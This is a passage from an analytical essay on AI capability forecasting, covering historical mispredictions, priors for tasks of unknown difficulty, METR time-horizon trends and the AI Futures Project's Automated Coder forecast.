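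The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts about these hard problems in November and December 2025. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set of problems soon after the survey closed. The forecast was about the best score on any set, so this result had already reached the experts' figure for 2030.

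A reader's comment on the institute's report points out that the set contained only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 62%. A model with a true rate of 14% would solve at least five about 5% of the time, and testing several models on several problem sets makes a lucky score more likely. The previous leaders had each solved one problem, all different, for a total of three. By that count, GPT-5.2 added two problems to those that some AI had solved. The experts probably predicted slower progress than occurred, but 15 problems are too few to measure by how much.

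### Go

Computers beat the world chess champion in 1997 but remained much weaker than professionals at Go, which has far more possible moves. In March 2014 the program Crazy Stone beat a Japanese professional only because it started with four extra stones on the board, a large advantage. Its programmer, Rémi Coulom, told *Wired* that year that it might take another ten years for a program to win without extra stones, but that he didn't like making predictions.

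DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. In DeepMind's own tests, AlphaGo gave Crazy Stone four free stones and won 77% of the games. In less than two years, Go programs had improved by at least the gap that had separated Crazy Stone from professionals.

Coulom knew the existing method better than almost anyone. His programs explored continuations by playing many games partly at random. AlphaGo kept the search but guided it with neural networks, which DeepMind trained on about 30 million positions from human games and then on games the program played against itself. It also used far more hardware than Go programmers normally had. The version that beat the European champion ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. Coulom's estimate reasonably assumed that Go programs would keep improving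 with roughly the same methods and resources.

### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that machine translation in important fields might be achieved in three to five years.

The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar, and the researchers had chosen sentences it could handle. The demonstration showed that a computer could translate such sentences, but it gave almost no evidence about ordinary texts, in which words have several meanings and six rules don't cover the grammar.

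Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early machine translation researcher, illustrated the difficulty in 1960 with the sentence "The box was in the pen," about a child who finds his toy box. To translate "pen" correctly, a reader has to know that toy boxes fit into playpens but not into writing pens. Adding words to the dictionary doesn't help, because it only adds more meanings to choose from. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which American government agencies had asked to review the field, found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation," and funding in the United States collapsed.

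Rough machine translation found some users in the 1970s, but decent translation of general text came only with programs that learned from large collections of translated documents. Translating general text required knowledge of the world that the demonstration sentences didn't, although it had looked like the same task with more words and more rules. Success on those sentences therefore didn't show how much harder general text would be.

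### Chess and the first step

In a November 1957 speech presenting work with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred computers from competing. Their program Logic Theorist had recently proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. Chess programs of the time played at a weak amateur level at best. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, almost forty years after the prediction.

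Bar-Hillel criticized this kind of reasoning in general. He argued that when a machine does something badly that no machine could do before, people conclude that a little more work will make it do the task well. But the step from being unable to do a task to doing it poorly may be much smaller than the step from doing it poorly to doing it well. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used this argument against AI research as a whole and called the mistake the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards landing on the moon.

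According to this argument, a forecast could be wrong for two reasons. Later steps on the scale may be much larger than the first, or the first step may lead in the wrong direction, so that further progress on the same path would never reach the target.

Chess fits the objection about size. Deep Blue searched through moves and countermoves, as the programs of the 1950s had, but it examined up to 200 million positions a second, whereas IBM's 1957 program considered a few thousand in about eight minutes. The approach eventually worked, but it had much further to go than Simon thought. Translation fits the objection about direction better, because the systems that eventually worked learned from examples instead of following rules that linguists had written.

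The first-step argument has a serious weakness as a forecasting tool. It gives a reason to doubt an early date but doesn't provide a later one, and it applies equally to first steps that turned out to be most of the progress needed. For example, someone could have made the same argument when models first scored 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4.

Chess programs later began to play people of every strength, so ratings filled the gap between beginner and champion. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), the inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the rise in those ratings and predicted that a computer would beat the best human players by 2000. He was right, although Simon had been wrong about the same milestone, because he had decades of results on a common scale and only had to extend the trend a short distance. Simon had relied on a few weak programs and a success in a different field.

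### Hilbert's three problems

In a lecture around 1920, the mathematician David Hilbert reportedly ranked three unsolved problems by how soon he expected a proof. He hoped to live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He said the youngest people in the room might see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, but nobody present would live to see a proof that $2^{\sqrt{2}}$ is transcendental, meaning it isn't a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

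Rodion Kuzmin's proof about $2^{\sqrt{2}}$ came first, in 1930, when Hilbert was still alive. It extended a method that Alexander Gelfond had published the year before. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem appeared in 1995, and the Riemann hypothesis is still open.

Every mathematician who had tried the three problems had failed to solve them, so Hilbert could not use past failures to rank the problems by difficulty. He had to judge how close existing ideas came to solving each one, and the decisive idea for $2^{\sqrt{2}}$ didn't exist yet.

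This story mainly shows that great expertise doesn't guarantee even the right order, let alone a date. It is weak evidence about expert judgement in general, because Carl Ludwig Siegel, who was in the audience, recalled it many years later, and because a random ranking of three problems would be exactly backwards one time in six.

### Why the forecasts missed

New methods were important for MATH, ARC-AGI-1 and Go. In each case, the old trend accurately reflected what the old method could do. Burnham counts at least three jumps of this kind for language models: around GPT-4, with the first reasoning models, and with coding agents that suddenly worked. That is roughly one every year and a half since early 2023. Forecasters can't reasonably assume that there will be no more, even though they can't be expected to name the next one.

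Gains from added computing power at test time are easier to anticipate. Minerva scored about 17 points higher on MATH when it made many attempts at each problem, and o3 passed 85% on ARC-AGI-1 with a larger computing budget. Both gains came from using more computing power on an existing model. A forecaster can allow for such gains by measuring how much today's systems improve with a larger computing budget and stating what budget the forecast assumes.

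Targeted training also helped systems succeed sooner. Minerva was trained on mathematical papers, o3 on ARC puzzles and AlphaGo on Go games. Developers are most likely to train this way when a benchmark is famous, which gives them a motive, and when its answers are easy to check, which lets them score practice attempts easily. Forecasters can infer less from success after such training, because a system that has practised on similar puzzles may not have improved as much on harder tasks of other kinds.

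Dostert and Simon expected progress too soon because the sentences and theorems their systems had handled differed from their targets in important ways, and neither forecaster had results on anything in between. The targets that were reached early were the same kind of task that testers had already measured, with fixed rules and clear scoring. Those features don't guarantee a short wait, since chess has them too and still took longer than Simon predicted. METR's month-long target is more like MATH or Go than translation, but a month of ordinary work in a company may depend on unstated knowledge, just as a translation can depend on knowing the size of a playpen.

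### Remembered failures and forgotten successes

These seven cases show how forecasts can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because they are famous for forecasts that were wrong or at least surprising. If forecasters make 100 predictions with well-calibrated 90% intervals, about ten results will fall outside those intervals. A review that covered only those ten would make the forecasters look unreliable, even though their intervals were as accurate as they claimed.

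Steinhardt's contest shows how much this selection can leave out. It covered four benchmarks, but people still retell the MATH result and rarely mention the other three. Results on MATH and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were far above the forecasts. Progress was somewhat faster than predicted on a video benchmark and somewhat slower on a test of whether image classifiers can resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

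Recent cases will also include too many benchmarks that were solved earlier than expected, because a long-term forecast can be proved too slow long before it can be proved too fast. If somebody predicted in 2025 that AI would solve a benchmark in 2035, we could learn within months that the forecast was too slow, but we couldn't learn before 2035 that it was too fast. The clearest examples of tasks that stayed unsolved are therefore decades old. Short-term forecasts avoid this problem, and some of them were too fast. In 2025 Epoch AI expected the best score on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld to rise from 42.5% to more than 85% by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, scored about 66% on a revised version.

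Other forecasts for 2025 were about right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed a survey of predictions made about a year in advance. The median forecasts were close for RE-Bench and FrontierMath but about 20 points too low for Cybench. On Epoch's index, the line fitted to systems released before September 2024 was slightly too low a year later.

METR's trend from early 2025 also held for a while. The best system then was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about an hour. At Kwa and colleagues' pace of 207 days per doubling, the horizon would reach 1.7 hours in August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month with a measured horizon of 2.3 hours, about three months ahead of the trend. By February 2026 the trend gave a little over 3 hours, but METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and even the low end of its wide interval was above the trend.

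Time horizons kept growing exponentially, as Kwa and colleagues expected, but faster than the long-run average rate. They had warned in their original paper that growth might have sped up in 2024. Forecasters who knew this could still underestimate growth. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a mid-January forecast of the time horizon for the end of 2026 that already looked clearly too low by early March.

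## Stating a forecast when the target's difficulty is unknown

If every system fails a task, those failures set only a lower limit on its difficulty. To turn this limit into a probability, a forecaster needs a prior over the task's difficulty, and the simplest priors also need an upper limit. A reader needs to know how the forecaster chose that upper limit to judge the forecast.

### An even spread over orders of magnitude

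Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) proposes a prior for the difficulty of one-off problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor. It defines difficulty as the amount of resources needed to solve the problem and assumes that any smaller amount achieves nothing.

1. People often don't know the difficulty of such a problem even to the nearest power of ten. As a rough test, they shouldn't be able to name a tenfold range that they think has more than a 30% chance of containing the answer.
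2. If they plot their belief against the logarithm of difficulty, the curve should therefore be wide. It should also be smooth, since they have no reason to strongly prefer one value over its neighbors.
3. A wide, smooth curve is roughly flat over its middle part, so a flat box is a usable approximation.

If $x$ is the lowest plausible difficulty and $y$ the highest, the chance of success by the time someone has spent $z$ is

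$$P = \frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}$$

Each doubling of resources then adds the same amount to the chance of success. If the plausible range is \$1 million to \$10 billion, each doubling adds 7.5 percentage points. Raising the upper limit to \$100 trillion halves that increase.

Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that the flat curve has to end somewhere, because otherwise it can't be a probability distribution. The limit also affects what a forecaster learns from failure. Someone who has spent \$100 million without success rules out every amount below that and rescales the remaining probabilities. With a limit of \$10 billion, the next doubling of spending has a 15% chance of success, twice its chance before the failure. This increase makes sense only if the forecaster trusts the limit.

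The Pareto distribution is an alternative prior with no upper limit. After someone has spent $z$ units of resources without success, the next unit has an $\alpha/z$ chance of success, where $\alpha$ sets how quickly the tail thins out. The forecaster has to choose $\alpha$ instead of a limit, and Cotton-Barratt suspects that people find a limit easier to estimate.

### A worked example

On METR's scale, difficulty is the logarithm of human time, so Cotton-Barratt's prior is spread evenly along the scale. In the earlier example, four systems with abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 each failed a target once, the slope is 1, and the best ability grows by one unit a year. In five years the best system will have an ability of 8, so it will have at least even odds of passing if the target's difficulty is 8 or less.

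Suppose the forecaster considers all difficulties from 3 to 13 equally likely. Before counting the failures, the chance is 50%. The forecaster then weights each difficulty by $L(D)$, the likelihood of the four failures. For an upper limit $U$,

$$P(D \le 8) = \frac{\int_3^8 L(D)\,dD}{\int_3^U L(D)\,dD} \approx \frac{4}{U-4}$$

| Upper limit | Before the failures | After one failure per system | After 100 failures per system | Median wait after one failure each |
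|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 50% | 44% | 5% | 5.5 years |
| 23 | 25% | 21% | 1.4% | 10.5 years |
| 103 | 5% | 4% | 0.2% | about 50 years |

Raising the upper limit from 13 to 23 halves the five-year probability, and the test results don't show which limit is right. Lowering the bottom of the range from 3 to 0 only changes the 44% to 46%, because the failures already make such low difficulties unlikely. A hundred failures per system would change the five-year probability a great deal if the attempts were independent, but the result would still depend on the upper limit.

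The formula also helps in judging someone else's forecast. In this example, a forecast of 80% implies an upper limit of about 9, only six units above the best system, while a forecast of 10% implies a limit of about 44. Asking for the reasons behind the limit is usually more productive than arguing about the percentage.

One objection to the even spread is that it depends on the scale. If each unit of difficulty stands for a doubling of human time, a forecaster who spread belief evenly over hours instead of their logarithm would start from 3%, not 50%. Cotton-Barratt uses the logarithm because the forecaster doesn't know the order of magnitude. That is a good reason for an open research problem but a weaker one for a project whose length a manager can estimate.

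The box also assigns too much probability to its lowest difficulties. Even the next small step gets its full share, even though nobody expects an extra \$100 to solve fusion today, as Cotton-Barratt points out. If logs show that systems never get past the first stage of a task, a forecaster should move some probability to higher difficulties.

A commenter on the essay objected that the task might be impossible. Cotton-Barratt answered that the prior assumes the task is possible, so the forecaster should multiply the result by the probability that it is. In the example, someone who initially saw a 10% chance that the task was impossible should raise this to 11% after the failures, which lowers the forecast from 44% to 40%.

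### Where an upper limit could come from

Another commenter asked whether the difficulty of any set of solved problems had actually followed a Pareto distribution. The research group AI Impacts has collected related data on how long mathematical conjectures stay open. Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that the group listed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. The group then estimated the share still open at each age, using both solved and unsolved conjectures. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted well.

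With that half-life, a conjecture has about a 3% chance of being resolved in any five years, and nine in ten are resolved within about 390 years. A forecaster could treat 390 years as a soft upper limit on the wait. The exponential curve also implies that a conjecture open for two centuries is as likely to be resolved next year as a new one. Under Cotton-Barratt's prior, by contrast, the chance of success in a given number of further years falls as the years of failure add up, until the limit is close.

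Bergal lists several biases, including that old conjectures may be more likely to be remembered if someone solved them, and that especially hard ones may be more famous. The data are also thinnest at the longest ages, where a forecaster needs them to set an upper limit. But the most serious problem is that the half-life measures years of work by people. Scientific American reports that language models found original proofs for at least two previously unsolved Erdős problems with little human input. A half-life of 117 years implies that fewer than one of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős would be solved in a year, but 17 have been solved since August 2026. In November, the blogger Zvi reported a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and Levent Alpoge (*AI #196*). If the proof is correct, Hilbert's three problems have been solved in exactly the reverse of the order he expected.

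Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, used years without success. The target was artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. Davidson asked what someone should believe who knew only how much effort had gone into AI research since 1956 and that it hadn't yet produced AGI. In the simplest version, each year is a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. If the forecaster would have given the first year a chance of $1/X$, then after $n$ failed years the chance of success in the next $m$ is

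$$P = \frac{m}{X+n+m-1}$$

Laplace's rule of succession, a classic formula for such cases, sets $X = 2$. Applied in 2020, it gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance in their first year, which is absurd. Davidson looked at how long other ambitious technologies and mathematical conjectures had taken, and chose a first-year chance between 1/1000 and 1/100. A value of 1/300 gives 4% by 2036, and 1/100 gives 9%. Defining trials by growth in research effort or computing power raises the estimate, because both were growing fast. Davidson's overall figure was 8%, with other plausible choices giving 1% to 18%.

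This method has no upper limit, but the first-year chance plays the same role. Choosing 1/300 means expecting a 50% chance of success within 300 years. Davidson calls the first-year chance the most important input and the hardest to pin down. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines* called the approach useless, arguing that a "first trial" has no sensible probability.

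A worse problem for a target on a difficulty scale is that the method leaves out measured progress. Each failed year lowers the estimated chance for the next one, even if the best system has moved a unit closer to the target. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) notes that the framework isn't suitable when a forecaster knows what fraction of the way researchers have come. The framework is also insensitive to small changes in the definition of the target, which are the differences a forecaster with a difficulty scale is trying to measure.

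Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extending trends works for tasks AI can already do at a minimal level but not for those it can't do at all. As an example, he reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, which mentions neither programming nor mathematics. For tasks beyond current systems, he reasons from the human brain, which proves that they are possible with limited resources.

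By his estimates, the brain performs about $10^{15}$ basic arithmetic operations a second, or $10^{24}$ by the age of 30. Developers already have that much computing power and, for most tasks, as much training data as a person sees in a lifetime. They lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution found one, and physical limits suggest that it used far less than $10^{45}$ operations. Erdil puts the computing power that developers have used so far at $10^{26}$ to $10^{30}$ operations and expects the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. Spreading belief evenly over the logarithm gives

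$$P = \frac{3}{45-30} = 20\%$$

or 16% from the lower starting point. He halves the figure to allow for errors in the argument, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He then says the true probability should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

Of the three sources, only this one gives a real upper limit, and it covers any cognitive task a person can do. But the limit is extremely loose. If evolution's search had needed at most $10^{35}$ operations, the same calculation would give 60%. The calculation also counts developers' computing power as a search comparable to evolution's. Because it treats human-level AI as a single target, it gives the same figure for a month-long software project as for any other cognitive task.

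For a target with a known human time, the conversion curve is a better first choice than any of the three broader priors because it is more specific. Suppose a forecaster thinks a month-long project is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to five ordinary doublings harder than a 30-hour task. If the time horizon starts at Mythos's 16 hours in April 2026 and doubles every 131 days, the best system has a 38% chance of reaching the target within one year and a 93% chance within two. Raising the upper limit to ten doublings lowers the two-year chance to 47%. The forecast still depends on the limit, but the forecaster can argue for a particular limit from evidence about long tasks. The broader priors are more useful for targets such as open mathematical problems, for which no one can give a human time.

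### What a forecast should report

A reader can check a forecast that goes beyond the measured tasks only if it includes at least the following:

1. The tested range and how many tasks lie near its upper end.
2. How the fit treated all-failed tasks, with the result for at least one alternative treatment.
3. The target's assumed place, as a range, with a reason for the upper limit.
4. The result under rival curves for growth and for converting human time to difficulty. In the worked example, growth of half a unit a year turns the 44% into 18%. Growth of two units a year turns it into 100%, which is a sign that the forecaster is taking the limit of 13 too literally. With a limit of 23, the same growth gives 47%.
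5. An observation that would change the forecast, and when it could be made.

Forecasters can easily neglect to include intermediate predictions, which others could check before the final date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits Anthropic for making a prediction but says it would have been better if it had been more precise and had included intermediate predictions.

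In the worked example, the natural test is to try the target on next year's best system, which should have an ability of 4. If the system fails once, the chance of reaching even odds by the original five-year date falls from 44% to 39%. If it passes, the chance rises to about 98%, and the choice between limits of 13 and 23 then hardly matters. A forecaster can publish both the 39% and the 98% before the test.

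### A forecast from August 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, updated its forecast in August 2026. The forecast's target is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The dates are for development that goes as fast as is technically feasible, without deliberate slowdowns.

The group is candid about the target's place on METR's scale. It says that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. It therefore gives more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. (A third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company.) In a simple version, Daniel Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today and 20 for the Automated Coder, and assumes that the excess over 1 doubles every five months.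 The wait is then

$$T = 5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

which leads to May 2028. The result is sensitive to today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. With 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible value, the date becomes April 2030. With the 4 that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, it becomes September 2027.

Even the highest of these estimates is far below 20, so on this measure too, most of the forecast goes beyond what has been observed. The growth rate is also uncertain. It is based on a rise from 1.25 to 4 within seven months in Anthropic's surveys, but the first figure is a median among selected heavy users of its coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo allows for some of this uncertainty by choosing a longer doubling time than the surveys imply.

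Switching from benchmark tasks to uplift doesn't remove the problem of all-failed tasks from the group's full model. One input to that model describes whether AI will learn the remaining coding tasks at about the same time or leave a long tail that only people can do. Today's uplift gives little information about that tail, for the same reason that failures give little information about difficulty.

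All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found surprising and somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs and all three methods feed into the same model. The group says its choices may have been subconsciously biased, and that Eli Lifland saw results from the simple version before setting his uplift inputs. The group handled unknown errors better. Brendan Halstead thought the model's probabilities of 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too confident, so he lowered them to 60% and 80%.

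The group also checks its earlier predictions, estimating that AI has progressed at 70 to 90% of the pace predicted in AI 2027. If progress continues at 75% of that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Readers can also test Kokotajlo's simple version, which implies an uplift of about 3 in January 2027 and 5 in June.

AI Futures Project's revisions show how wide the interval should be. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), a new statistical model put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November the group had published another update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists under the title "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All." In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi describes that update as a response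 to METR's report from inside Anthropic. He puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, lower than the group's estimate.

Of the five items, the August forecast does well on the target's place and on checking past predictions. It is weakest on the limits of its evidence, because readers have to work out how far an uplift of 20 is beyond anything observed.

### Whether to go beyond the tested range

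Some researchers would rather not extrapolate this far. Nguyen and Fithian doubt that even extending METR's benchmark beyond 30 hours will be easy. Kwa, in a note for METR, calls speculation about the effects of horizons of months or years "fraught," partly because the kind of task the suite samples is not precisely defined, so reasonable people could extend the suite in different ways and find different trends.

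*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It fitted two different success curves to AI results on a collection of mathematical programming problems. The curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons, but the paper still treats the horizons as summaries of that benchmark because they depend on the human times, the kind of task and the mix of attempts.

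These are good reasons not to present an extrapolated date as a measurement, but they don't help someone who has to decide now whether to prepare for the target. Cotton-Barratt argues that people who choose between projects of unknown difficulty are already making implicit judgements about their chances of success, and that an explicit number at least lets others criticize those judgements. A forecast that stops at the tested range can also mislead, because readers may take the lack of a date to mean that the target is far away.

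The best compromise is to publish the measurement and the extrapolation separately, and to make the extrapolation only as precise as the decision requires. Suppose a precaution costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent if the target arrived within five years. It is worth taking at any probability above 10%, so it doesn't matter whether the probability is 44% or 21%. If the precaution costs a third of the loss, it is worth taking at 44% but not at 21%, so the decision depends on which upper limit the forecaster assumes. The forecaster should then report both figures with the reasons for each limit, because a single average would hide that choice.
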